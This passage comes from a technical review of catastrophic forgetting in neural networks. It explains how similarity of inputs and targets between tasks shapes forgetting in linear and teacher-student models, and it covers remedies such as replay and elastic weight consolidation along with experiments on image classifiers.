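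where $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest principal angle and $P_Aw^*$ is, up to sign, the error that remains after task A. In the two-weight example this error has length 1 at every angle, so the bound is $\tfrac12\cos^2\theta$. At 80° that is almost exactly right. At 45° it is 0.25, twice the true value, and at 10° it is 0.485, more than thirty times too high. The missing factor is $\sin^2\theta$. The bound treats the whole remaining error as something that B will correct, although nearly aligned inputs reveal very little of it.

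Evron and colleagues also give a counterexample with four weights. Task A has the single input $(1,0,0,0)$. Task B has the same input and target, plus the input $(0,1,0,0)$. Training on B needs to change only the second weight, so the model forgets nothing, but the looser bound still allows forgetting of ¼.

The reply is convincing when a linear model is trained once on each of two consistent tasks. The overlap matrix is still useful, because overlap determines how much of a given correction on B reaches A. If B required a correction of the same length at every angle, forgetting would rise with alignment, as Doan and colleagues concluded. Small angles also cause the most forgetting after many repetitions.

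### Random rotations and spare weights

Many benchmarks create the second task by scrambling the inputs of the first. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues analyse a linear version of this procedure in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). They start from any task that a linear model with $p$ weights can fit, pick a random subspace with $m$ of the $p$ dimensions, and rotate the inputs randomly within it, leaving the targets unchanged. The fraction $\alpha = m/p$ measures how dissimilar the tasks are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when the rotation affects every direction.

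The result also depends on the number of spare weights. Let $d$ be the number of independent directions in the data. If $p$ is much larger than $d$, the model is highly overparameterised. If $p = d$, it is at the interpolation threshold, where it has just enough weights to fit the task. Goldfarb and colleagues derive the forgetting of task A for every combination of $\alpha$ and $d/p$, averaged over rotations and for the least favourable data. After rescaling for the size of the inputs and weights, the two extremes are

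$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2 \ \text{ when } p \gg d, \qquad 2\alpha \ \text{ when } p = d .$$

The hump in the highly overparameterised case comes from the same two factors as before. Take a task with one input of length 1 and target 1. In a space with many dimensions, the rotation leaves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the input's squared length in place and turns the rest to a nearly orthogonal direction, so the old and new inputs have an inner product of about $1-\alpha$. After training on task A, the model's output on the new input is about $1-\alpha$, so its error is about $\alpha$. Correcting this error changes the output on the old input by about $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and squaring that change gives the formula. The peak is $1/16$, at $\alpha = 1/2$. The angle between the inputs is then 60° rather than 45°, because both inputs have the same target, which makes the error on B $1-\cos\theta$ rather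 than $\sin\theta$.

At the interpolation threshold, forgetting rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. Goldfarb and colleagues explain the difference by the angles that random rotations produce. In a plane, a random direction makes an average angle of 45° with a fixed one, which is the worst case for a single round. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to a fixed one, which is harmless. A complete rotation therefore produces harmless angles when the model has many spare weights, but harmful ones when it has few.

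This explanation works near the threshold but not exactly at it. When $p = d$, each task's inputs span the whole space, so all the principal angles are 0° and there would be no forgetting if the tasks had a joint solution. But the tasks contradict each other, because each one determines every weight and the weights that fit B are a rotated copy of those that fit A. This contradiction causes the forgetting at the threshold. Training on B replaces A's weights with B's, and the expected squared distance between them, relative to their squared length, is $2\alpha$. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, a joint solution exists with high probability once $p$ is at least $2d$.

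The hump appears only with more spare capacity than that. With ten weights per independent data direction, the formula gives forgetting of about 0.06 for a partial rotation ($\alpha = ½$) and 0.12 for a complete one ($\alpha = 1$), so the most dissimilar tasks still interfere most. With a hundred weights per direction, it gives about 0.06 and 0.01. The extra weights greatly reduce forgetting after a complete rotation but barely affect it after a partial one. Test error showed the same change in simulations with noisy data, where forgetting was greatest for complete rotations with 500 weights and for intermediate rotations with 3,000.

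#### The permuted-MNIST test

Goldfarb and colleagues then tested whether real networks behave this way, using MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In each new task they shuffled only the pixels inside a central square. The wider the square, the less similar the tasks are. At a width of 0 the tasks are identical, and at 28 the whole image is shuffled. They trained two-layer networks on up to four such tasks in a row, with 100 passes through the data per task, and averaged the test error over ten runs.

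Networks with 400 hidden units forgot most when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide. Such a square covers between a third and three quarters of the image, and the linear formula peaks at one half. The match is only rough, since the margins of these images are mostly blank and shuffling blank pixels changes little.

With 20 hidden units, the network could still fit the training data and had a similar test error on a single task. But the hump became less pronounced, and fully scrambled tasks caused about as much forgetting as partly scrambled ones. Networks of widths 400 and 40 showed the same contrast on a harder dataset of handwritten letters. These results support the predicted direction of change, although the narrow networks never showed the clear, steady rise that the linear model shows at its threshold. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that width corresponds only loosely to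 $p/d$, because in the linear model that ratio directly controls how much the two tasks' inputs overlap.

### Changing the targets instead of the inputs

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, hold the input distribution fixed and vary the rule that produces the targets. Each task has its own true weight vector, called its teacher, and $n$ random training inputs with $p$ independent Gaussian coordinates. Similarity is the squared distance between teachers, $\|w_2^* - w_1^*\|^2$. They measure the error on a task by the squared distance between the model's weights and the teacher, which is equivalent to the error on new, noise-free data. With $r = 1 - n/p$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected forgetting of the first of two tasks is

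$$\mathbb{E}[F] = -r(1-r)\|w_1^*\|^2 + (1-r)\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2 + \frac{nr\sigma^2}{p-n-1}.$$

Forgetting rises linearly with the squared distance between teachers. With twice as many weights as training examples, no noise, and teachers of length 1, forgetting is −0.25 for identical teachers, 0.75 for orthogonal ones, and 1.75 for opposite ones. It is negative for identical teachers because the second task adds data for the same rule, which improves performance on the first.

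There is no hump because changing the teacher doesn't change the inputs. The random draw determines how much the two tasks' inputs overlap, and the average overlap is the same whether or not the teachers agree. Moving the teachers further apart only increases the error the second task has to correct.

Lin and colleagues connect this with reports that forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity. Two tasks that use the same features but need opposite readout weights cause more forgetting than two tasks with no features in common. Someone who measured only shared features would place the opposed tasks somewhere between identical and unrelated, and would see forgetting peak at intermediate similarity.

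Their model is of little use for studying very large numbers of weights. If $p$ grows while $n$ stays fixed, expected forgetting falls to zero, but the model then has almost nothing to forget because, as Goldfarb and colleagues object, its predictions become no better than always predicting zero.

#### When dissimilar tasks appear to reduce forgetting

Lin and colleagues find a four-task case where making two tasks less similar reduces average forgetting. The first two tasks share features, and the last two use a separate set. In the formula for forgetting, the distance between the first two teachers has a coefficient proportional to $r^3 + r^2 - r$. This coefficient is negative, so a larger distance reduces forgetting, when $r$ is below about 0.62, which means the model has fewer than about 2.6 weights per training example.

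Partly similar tasks can show the most forgetting in part because forgetting is measured as the error on a task at the end of training minus the error just after learning it. A dissimilar first task gives the model a worse starting point for the second, so it learns the second less well and has less to forget later. The average error over all tasks at the end of training, which involves no subtraction, always rises as the teachers become less similar.

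Lin and colleagues checked both results with convolutional networks on MNIST, where each task was to decide whether a digit belonged to a chosen subset. With two tasks, forgetting fell as the subsets shared more digits, but with four tasks, it rose as the first two subsets shared more. Each result is an average over only three random seeds.

### Longer sequences and the order of tasks

Two nearly aligned tasks cause little forgetting in a single round, but a long chain of them can erase the first task almost completely. Evron and colleagues construct such chains. Suppose each of 100 further tasks in a two-weight model differs from the one before by 0.9°. Each projection turns the remaining error by 0.9° and shortens it by about 0.01%, so by the end the error has turned by 90° and kept 98.8% of its length. An error that initially had no effect on the first task's output now affects it fully,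 and the loss on that task is about 0.98, compared with 0.0002 after a single step. High similarity between neighbouring tasks therefore does not guarantee that a long sequence will cause little forgetting.

Larger differences between neighbours can help. When the model trains on a new task, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 = \|w_{t-1} - w^*\|^2 - \|w_t - w_{t-1}\|^2 ,$$

so a longer step brings the weights closer to the joint solution. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, study orders that follow this idea by always choosing the remaining task that moves the weights furthest, or the one with the largest current loss. Both rules reduced the average loss over all tasks faster than a random order did, on synthetic regression data and on image classification with a frozen network and a trainable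 last layer. The loss-based rule worked as well when they estimated the losses from 1% of the data.

The guarantees for the greedy order are weaker than these experiments suggest. For a random order, the average loss after $k$ tasks is at most of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. Tsipory and colleagues construct collections of tasks on which the greedy order, using each task once, leaves a loss that does not shrink towards zero as the number of tasks grows. If the learner can repeat tasks, greedy selection converges, with a bound of order $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$. They propose a mixture of greedy and random selection that keeps the guarantees of the random order.

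Lin and colleagues also find that variety early in a sequence reduces forgetting. When a sequence of four or six tasks has equal numbers of two kinds, strictly alternating them is best. If one task differs from all the others, it should come in the first half of the sequence, but not first.

#### Online learning

All of these analyses except the simulations and network tests let the model fit each task completely before moving on. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, study learners that see each example once, and their results cover convex losses in general, not only squared error. Like Lin and colleagues, they measure forgetting by the distance from the model's weights to each task's best weights. In their upper bounds, the squared distance between two tasks' best weights always has a non-negative coefficient, so making tasks less similar never lowers the bound.

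This does not rule out that less similar tasks sometimes cause less forgetting, because an upper bound can rise while the true value falls, as happened with the bound that Doan and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this kind cannot show forgetting peaking at intermediate similarity.

Cao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with a steady rise in forgetting as tasks become less similar. They trained small networks on six tasks and varied how similar the last task was to the first. On permuted MNIST, they reshuffled 0%, 40% or 100% of the pixel positions. Accuracy on earlier tasks changed by +0.6, −4.5 and −5.5 percentage points respectively from its level just after each task was learned. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the corresponding changes were −22.4, −23.7 and −26.5 points. The 40% setting is in the range where Goldfarb and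 colleagues' wide networks forgot most, yet complete reshuffling was slightly worse here. The two tests are hard to compare directly, because Cao and colleagues trained for a single pass, placed four other tasks in between, and averaged over all the tasks.

Their advice on order depends on the learner. The quantity $q = 4(1-\gamma\mu)^n$ measures how much the starting weights still affect the bound after a task with $n$ examples, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $\mu$ the minimum curvature of the loss. If $q$ is below 1, the bound favours spacing similar tasks apart, in line with the alternating orders above. If $q$ is above 1, or the loss has no minimum curvature, it favours placing them together. In the experiments, placing two similar tasks next to each other worked slightly better than separating them. Moving them to opposite ends of the sequence lowered the accuracy change on earlier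 tasks by 0.6 points on permuted MNIST and 2.5 points on CIFAR-100.

### What produces a hump and what produces a steady rise

For two tasks, the shape of the curve depends on how similarity changes the correction that B requires and the share of that correction that affects A. The analyses that reach different conclusions vary these two quantities differently.

| Analysis | Correction B requires as tasks become less similar | Share that reaches A | Forgetting |
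|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, one round | Grows | Shrinks | Hump |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, many spare weights | Grows | Shrinks | Hump |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, at the threshold | Grows | Stays complete | Rises with dissimilarity |
| Lin and colleagues, two tasks | Grows | Stays the same on average | Rises with dissimilarity |
| Doan and colleagues, upper bound | Treated as independent of the angle | Shrinks | Rises with similarity |

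In the table, forgetting rises steadily with similarity in one case and falls steadily with it in the other, so evidence for one trend is not evidence for the other. The claim that forgetting "increases with similarity" or "decreases with similarity" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the inputs, the targets or both have changed.

The hump depends especially on the assumption that similar inputs have similar targets. In the two-weight example, B's target was $\sin\theta$, which approaches A's target of 0 as the inputs come together. Suppose instead that B's target is 1 at every angle. The model then has to make a correction of length 1 at every angle, and the forgetting of A is $\cos^2\theta$, which is 0.03 at 80°, 0.5 at 45° and 0.97 at 10°. A joint solution still exists at any angle above zero, but its weights must have length $1/\sin\theta$, which is 5.8 at 10° and breaks the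 limit of 1 that Evron and colleagues impose. Forgetting is now greatest when the inputs are most similar. Unlearning resembles this case when it requires a new answer on inputs close to ones the model should still answer as before.

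## Shared inputs, shared outputs and reused units

In the two-weight example, fixing B's target moved the worst forgetting from intermediate to complete overlap, so the similarity of the inputs and that of the required outputs should be treated separately. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, varies the two independently in a linear model and derives the amount of forgetting for every combination.

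### A linear model with two similarities

In this teacher-student model, a trainable network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher. Each example starts from a short random vector $s$ of hidden causes. One matrix turns $s$ into the input, $x = Ms$, and another turns it into the correct output, $y = Ts$. For handwritten digits, $s$ would describe the digit, $M$ would determine how it looks on the page, and $T$ would determine the correct output. The student receives only $x$ and computes its output with a single weight matrix, which it uses for both tasks.

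Task A has matrices $M_A$ and $T_A$, and task B has $M_B$ and $T_B$. The feature correlation $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the entries of $M_A$ and $M_B$, and the readout correlation $\rho_b$ is the correlation between the entries of $T_A$ and $T_B$. (The subscripts $a$ and $b$ do not refer to the tasks.) With $\rho_a = 1$ and $\rho_b = 0$, familiar inputs require new outputs, as in Osgood's case of an old cue with a new response. With $\rho_a = 0$ and $\rho_b = 1$, new inputs require the old outputs.

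Hiratani assumes that there are far more inputs than hidden causes, which makes the forgetting easy to follow. After task A, the student responds to one of B's inputs with approximately $\rho_a T_A s$, a weakened version of A's answer. The correct answer is $T_B s$, so the error is $(T_B - \rho_a T_A)s$. If the outputs are scaled so that the squared size of a correct answer averages 1, the average squared error on B before training on it is

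$$E_B = 1 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + \rho_a^2 .$$

Training on B removes this error, and the correction changes the outputs on A's inputs by $\rho_a$ times as much. Forgetting is therefore

$$F = \rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1).$$

As in the earlier linear models, forgetting is the squared overlap multiplied by the squared error that B corrects. The readout correlation affects only the error.

Hiratani reports both quantities as improvements over an untrained student, which outputs zero and has an error of 1. Transfer is the improvement on B before training on B, $1 - E_B = \rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a)$. Retention is the improvement on A that remains after training on B, $1 - F = 1 - \rho_a^2(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$. A retention of 1 means the student has lost nothing, and a negative value means it does worse on A than it did before any training.

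| Feature correlation $\rho_a$ | Readout correlation $\rho_b$ | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.6875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When tasks A and B have the same inputs but unrelated outputs, the student ends up giving B's answers to A's inputs. If each task's answers have an average squared size of 1, the average squared error on A is then 2, twice the error of always answering zero. When B has new inputs but the same outputs as A, training on B does not affect A.

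This damage can occur even when the outputs partly agree. With identical features, transfer and retention both equal $2\rho_b - 1$, which is negative when the readout correlation $\rho_b$ is below 0.5. For a given readout correlation, transfer is highest when the feature similarity $\rho_a$ equals $\rho_b$. More feature similarity then reduces transfer, because the student responds strongly to features it has already learned and too much of that response is wrong for the new task.

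### How similar the outputs must be for a hump

When $\rho_b = 1$, forgetting is $\rho_a^2(1-\rho_a)^2$. This is Goldfarb and colleagues' formula $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$ with $\alpha = 1 - \rho_a$, and it peaks at half overlap. Hiratani's plots show that the peak survives only near $\rho_b = 1$. The exact limit follows from a short derivation made here from the retention formula. The slope of forgetting is

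$$\frac{dF}{d\rho_a} = 2\rho_a\,(2\rho_a^2 - 3\rho_b\rho_a + 1).$$

An intermediate peak requires the bracket to change sign, which happens only if $9\rho_b^2 > 8$, or

$$\rho_b > \frac{2\sqrt2}{3} \approx 0.943 .$$

Below this value, forgetting rises steadily with feature overlap and is worst when the features are identical. Hiratani's appendix gives the same number as part of a condition on activity gating, a method that rescales $\rho_a$.

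Just above the threshold, the peak is small. At $\rho_b = 0.95$, forgetting rises to 0.079 at $\rho_a = 0.625$, dips to 0.077 at $\rho_a = 0.8$, and climbs to 0.1 at complete overlap. Partial overlap causes more forgetting than complete overlap only when $\rho_b$ exceeds about 0.963. At $\rho_b = 0.5$, which many people would call moderate output similarity, forgetting is 0.19 at half overlap and 1 at complete overlap.

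In this model, the hump appears only when the tasks' outputs are almost identical. Benchmarks that shuffle pixels but keep the labels meet this condition, and Hiratani notes that they test a relatively harmless kind of dissimilarity.

To test the formulas outside the linear model, Hiratani trained a network with one hidden layer on a modified permuted-MNIST task. Each digit's binary code (1001 for a nine) served as its hidden causes, and a random matrix turned this code into the target output. Hiratani varied feature similarity by shuffling some of the pixels and readout similarity by changing the matrix. Transfer and retention both fell below zero when familiar images were paired with new outputs, while shuffled images with the old outputs gave high retention and no transfer, as predicted. When the outputs were nearly identical, retention was lowest at intermediate feature similarity, but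 this dip disappeared after long training.

The theory cannot explain that change because it describes the state after training has converged, and its student has no hidden layer in which to form new features.

### Networks that learn their own features

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) analyses student networks that use the same hidden layer for both tasks but a separate readout for each. In the simplest case, each teacher network has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student could learn both tasks perfectly by using one unit for each.

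Each hidden unit passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped function. Feature similarity $V$ is the cosine between the two teachers' weight vectors. The inputs are random numbers from the same distribution in both tasks, but the tasks differ in which direction of the input space determines the answer. In Hiratani's model, the input patterns change between tasks.

Lee and colleagues track the overlaps between the student's weight vectors and the teachers'. When the number of inputs is very large and each training example is new, the student's error depends only on these overlaps and the readout weights, and the overlaps follow a closed set of differential equations. The solutions closely matched simulations with 10,000 inputs.

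Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values of $V$. With orthogonal teachers, the error on task A stayed low for a while after the switch to task B and then rose. With identical teachers, it rose immediately but then fell and settled at a fairly low level. That immediate rise probably comes from B's new readout, which starts untrained and so makes errors even though the hidden layer already suits the task. Correcting those errors disturbs the shared weights.

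Greater similarity between the teachers also sped up learning of task B at first, but later only students whose tasks were close to orthogonal escaped a plateau and kept improving. A student starting from random weights learned task B without difficulty, so the weights that solved task A were a poor starting point for a related task, even though the network had room for both.

#### When to measure forgetting

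When each teacher has only one hidden unit, the similarity of the teachers' output weights can't be usefully varied. Lee and colleagues therefore also simulated networks with hundreds of hidden units and 15 inputs. They varied the similarity of the teachers' hidden weights and of their output weights, and measured forgetting in three ways. The most harmful kind of similarity depended on the measure.

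- **Initial rate:** Forgetting began faster when the readouts were more similar. The initial rate of transfer depended roughly on the sum of the two similarities.
- **Maximum:** The peak was lowest when the features were orthogonal and the readouts identical. It was highest in a narrow band of tasks that were very similar but not the same.
- **Long run:** Forgetting was lowest when the tasks were identical and highest when their total similarity was moderate.

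Nearly identical tasks can cause a large temporary loss that further training on task B repairs. When the total of the two similarities was fixed, forgetting was worst if they were about equal. When only one similarity varied, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value.

High readout similarity speeds up forgetting in these simulations but protects task A in Hiratani's model, probably because the output layers differ. Hiratani's student has one set of outputs, so a new answer to a familiar input has to replace the old one. With separate readouts, interference with task A arises only through the shared hidden layer and grows with the inner product of the two readouts, as in the frozen-feature formula. Any claim about readout similarity therefore needs to specify whether the tasks share output weights.

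The hump also depends on details of the network and its training. Students with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative sums and leave other sums unchanged, initially showed a hump too. But 50,000 steps after the switch, forgetting simply fell as the tasks became more similar. The link between greater similarity and faster initial forgetting disappeared when the student had not learned task A well before the switch.

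### Reusing a unit or activating an idle one

The 2021 analysis showed that the hump exists but did not explain its cause. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) explains it by following the student's two hidden units through the switch between tasks. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

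During task A, one unit aligns with A's teacher and the other stays almost inactive. This division of labour is called specialisation, and the explanation assumes it. What happens in task B depends on how well the specialised unit already fits B's teacher:

1. If the teachers are nearly identical, the student reuses the specialised unit. The unit moves briefly and then returns to its old weights, which are correct for both tasks. The idle unit stays mostly idle, and task A loses little.
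2. If the teachers are orthogonal, the specialised unit is of no use for B. The idle unit becomes active and aligns with B's teacher, and the specialised unit barely moves. Task A again loses little.
3. If the teachers are partly similar, the specialised unit already produces part of B's answer. Gradient descent turns it further towards B's teacher and uses the idle unit for the rest. Task A's readout still relies on the specialised unit, which no longer points in A's direction, so A's answers become wrong.

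In the third case, a good solution exists in which the student leaves the specialised unit unchanged and learns B entirely with the idle one. Gradient descent doesn't find this solution because the loss for B doesn't favour it, and adjusting a partly suitable unit lowers the loss immediately.

The hump arises because reuse increases with similarity, while the damage that a given amount of reuse does to A decreases. If, for example, reuse were proportional to $V$ and the damage per unit of reuse to $1 - V$, the total damage would be proportional to $V(1-V)$ and would peak at $V = 0.5$. The real curves are not straight lines, but this example has the same form as the linear results, where an overlap that grows with similarity is multiplied by an error that shrinks.

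#### Evidence for the explanation

In the solutions of the differential equations, one unit's weight vector had a squared length close to 1 before the switch and pointed almost exactly along A's teacher, while the other's squared length was close to 0. Just after the switch, the more similar the teachers were, the faster the specialised unit changed and the more slowly the idle unit changed. Lee and colleagues also calculated the error on A that would result if the specialised unit turned completely towards B's teacher. This error was largest for orthogonal teachers and fell steadily with similarity.

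Networks trained on images have no known teacher to compare their units with, so Lee and colleagues switched off one hidden unit at a time and measured how much the test error increased. They used small networks on two-class problems from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and made the second task by taking a weighted mixture of the first task's images and labels with those of another problem. Forgetting was again worst for intermediate mixtures. After the first task, one or two of the eight units accounted for most of the performance. The more similar the second task was to the first, the more performance on it depended on these same units.

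The image experiment supports the account less directly than the equations do. Switching off units shows which ones a task relies on, but it does not show that changes to those units caused the forgetting. The mixture also changes images and labels together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of feature similarity and readout similarity. Even a completely new clothing problem shares edges and other basic features with the old one. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off applies to larger networks, where it might involve groups of units.

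#### Without specialisation, the hump can disappear

The assumption that one unit specialises does not always hold. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that specialisation depends strongly on the starting weights.

They explain this as a race between hidden units. In a linear network with two hidden units and one output, each unit forms a path from the inputs to the output. With suitably scaled inputs, the learning speed of a path depends on

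$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2},$$

where $s$ now stands for the strength of the relationship still to be learned, and $\lambda$ is the square of the path's output weight minus the squared length of its input weights. Gradient descent with small steps leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so a path that starts with a large imbalance keeps its advantage. As this path learns, it accounts for more of the data, which reduces $s$ for the other path and slows it further. If the fast path finishes before the slow one gets going, the slow unit stays idle. If both start with similar imbalances, they share the work.

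In non-linear students with two hidden units, the difference between the units' starting output weights affected specialisation most. This was true for both S-shaped units and ReLUs, although earlier work had attributed specialisation mainly to the type of unit.

When both units learned redundant versions of task A, no idle unit remained for task B. The student then reused its whole hidden layer at every level of similarity, and forgetting fell steadily as the tasks became more similar. Forgetting also fell steadily with similarity in some students that had specialised on task A, if B's readout started with large and very unequal weights, which again pushed them towards reuse. Jarvis and colleagues found qualitatively similar results on a task built from MNIST.

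This is a second way the hump can disappear, with the opposite trend from Hiratani's. In the linear model, identical features become the worst case when outputs are less similar, whereas in students without specialised units the worst case is orthogonal features, because even an unrelated task has to change the units that task A uses. A network's final accuracy on task A does not predict which pattern will occur, since specialised and redundant solutions can perform equally well before the switch.

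### Replay and weight penalties

If harmful reuse causes the forgetting, a method should help to the extent that it prevents such reuse. Lee and colleagues tested two common remedies in the two-unit student. Replay mixes examples from task A into the training on task B. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to task A:

$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2 .$$

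Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\theta_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A. The importance $I_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions on task A are to small changes in its weights.

Stronger penalties generally reduced forgetting, but more similar tasks needed a stronger penalty before it had much effect, because the tendency to reuse the specialised unit was stronger. At the highest strength, the penalty effectively froze that unit, and the student had to learn B with the idle one. The error on A then followed almost the same course at every level of similarity except for identical teachers, where the penalty made less difference. Suppressing reuse therefore removed most of the effect of similarity, which is better evidence for the reuse explanation than the masking experiment provides.

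Replay also reduced forgetting, and worked much better than EWC when the teachers were nearly identical or orthogonal. In those cases, the error on A kept falling during training on B. But partly similar tasks remained the hardest, even when the student replayed one example from A at every step on B. For some of these tasks, a strong EWC penalty gave a lower error on A than this heavy replay, although the penalty also stopped the student from improving further on A.

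Lee and colleagues then reset the network to random weights at the switch and trained it on both tasks together. For partly similar tasks, this gave a lower error on both A and B than continuing from A's solution with the same replay. The two tasks were therefore compatible, and the student had enough units for them. Starting from a solution to A made the joint solution harder to reach, an effect they call catastrophic slowing. Replay corrects errors on A after the specialised unit has started to move, but it does not determine which unit the student uses for B.

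#### Why a penalty can succeed in one network and fail in another

Hiratani compares three weight penalties. The simplest, the Euclidean penalty, discourages all weight changes equally. It protects task A only by making the student worse at learning, so retention is best at an intermediate strength. When the tasks' features half overlap and their outputs are unrelated, retention is 0.69 without a penalty and, by Hiratani's formula, about 0.71 with the best Euclidean penalty.

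The full Fisher information matrix penalizes $(W - W_A)M_A$, the change in the outputs on A's inputs, where $W_A$ holds the weights after task A. Weight changes that don't affect those outputs are not penalized. The solution takes the directions that B's inputs use, subtracts the part they share with A's, and changes the weights along what remains, which corrects the outputs for B without affecting those for A. Retention is then almost perfect for any readout correlation, as long as the features are not identical and the number of inputs is large enough compared with the number of hidden causes. Transfer is the same as without a penalty. In the example with half-overlapping features, retention rises to nearly 1.

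EWC keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, one importance value per weight. In Hiratani's linear model, this loses most of the full penalty's benefit, because the knowledge of task A lies in particular combinations of weights, while the individual weights are all about equally important. A diagonal penalty cannot distinguish harmful combinations of changes from harmless ones, so it behaves much more like the Euclidean penalty.

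In the two-unit student, a diagonal penalty works because one unit holds the solution to A and the other's weights have little importance. Jarvis and colleagues confirmed that this depends on specialisation. Students with a specialised unit learned both tasks well at a range of penalty strengths. When the units were redundant, EWC gave them equal importance. A strong penalty then protected A but blocked B, a weak one allowed B to overwrite A, and no strength in between preserved A while allowing the student to learn B.

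The permuted-MNIST experiment fits this explanation. There, contrary to the linear theory, the diagonal penalty came much closer than the Euclidean penalty to an approximation of the full Fisher penalty. Hiratani attributes this to sparse activity in the hidden layer, which concentrates importance in fewer weights.

Activity gating reduces overlap by switching off a random set of inputs for each task. If a fraction $\alpha$ stays active, the formulas for transfer and retention still hold with $\alpha\rho_a$ in place of $\rho_a$. Averaged over all combinations of the two similarities, keeping 75% of the inputs active raises retention from 0.72 to 0.85 and transfer from 0.17 to 0.19. Switching off more inputs improves average retention further but reduces transfer, because the tasks then also share fewer useful features.

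In the linear model, restricting which weights could change while leaving all the inputs active changed neither measure. Because the model had so many spare weights, the remaining trainable ones changed more to correct the same error on task B, and the effect on task A was the same.

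## What experiments on trained networks find

Forgetting occurs in one specialised unit in the two-unit student and in the last layer in the frozen-feature model. Networks of practical size may not behave like either, so Ramasesh and colleagues tested three standard image classifier designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) to see which layers cause forgetting and how the damage depends on task similarity. Researchers have since studied which particular facts or examples are damaged when a language model is fine-tuned, and have found that similarity predicts this damage less well than the theory suggests.

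### Where an image network forgets

Ramasesh and colleagues used two kinds of task sequence. In the first, split CIFAR-10, each half of the classes has its own readout. The second uses the broad categories of CIFAR-100 and keeps the labels the same while changing the pictures, so "aquatic mammals" might contain only dolphins in task A and only whales in task B. Both tasks share one readout, and the network gets no indication of which task a picture comes from.

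To see which layers change, they compared each layer's activations before and after task B using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ hold a layer's activations for one image before task B, and the same row of $Y$ its activations for that image afterwards, with the average over images subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

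where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall rescaling, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. In both sequences, scores stayed high in the layers near the input and fell in the layers near the output.

A layer can change without causing forgetting, so the researchers also tested the effect of undoing the changes. After training on task B of split CIFAR-10, they reset a block of layers to the weights it had at the end of task A. Resetting the layers nearest the output, excluding the readout, restored much of the accuracy on task A, while resetting the same number of layers nearest the input helped much less. Freezing the layers nearest the input during task B hardly affected accuracy on that task, so changing them was not necessary for learning it.

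The damaged network kept much of its information about task A but mostly lost the mapping from its features to the right answers. DenseNet's accuracy on task A fell from 87% to 48% after it was trained on task B. Ramasesh and colleagues then trained a new linear classifier on the damaged network's internal activations, and it reached 80%. The same kind of classifier reached only 45% on the activations of an untrained network. For ResNet and VGG, the new classifier came within about one percentage point of the original accuracy. It also relied more on earlier layers than a classifier trained on the undamaged network did.

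Training only the new readout for up to five passes through the data, before training the rest of the network, reduced forgetting in all three designs with almost no loss of performance on task B. This fits the suggestion that an untrained readout causes the immediate rise in error in Lee and colleagues' student. Making the networks wider, over a roughly tenfold range of parameter counts, barely changed forgetting. In Goldfarb and colleagues' linear model, extra weights help mainly when the tasks have almost nothing in common. The two halves of CIFAR-10 share many visual features, so this result doesn't contradict the model.

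It is less clear where forgetting occurs in language models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, caused the clearest change at the final layer. But the similarity score there was 0.990, compared with 0.997 for LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports the largest change in the middle layers of open-weight models. Changes in activations do not show which layers cause the errors. Determining that would take reset tests like those on image networks.

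### When similar tasks cause less forgetting, and when they cause more

In one experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs, and then trained it on either another pair of animals (cats and horses) or a pair of vehicles (planes and cars). The network forgot less of the first task when the second pair was also animals.

In the other set-up, the network first learned four classes: deer, dog, ship and truck. When it then learned to tell cats from horses, accuracy fell more for deer and dogs than for ships and trucks, so in this case the classes more similar to the new ones were forgotten more. The pattern held across the three network designs, except that in VGG accuracy fell about as much for trucks as for the animals.

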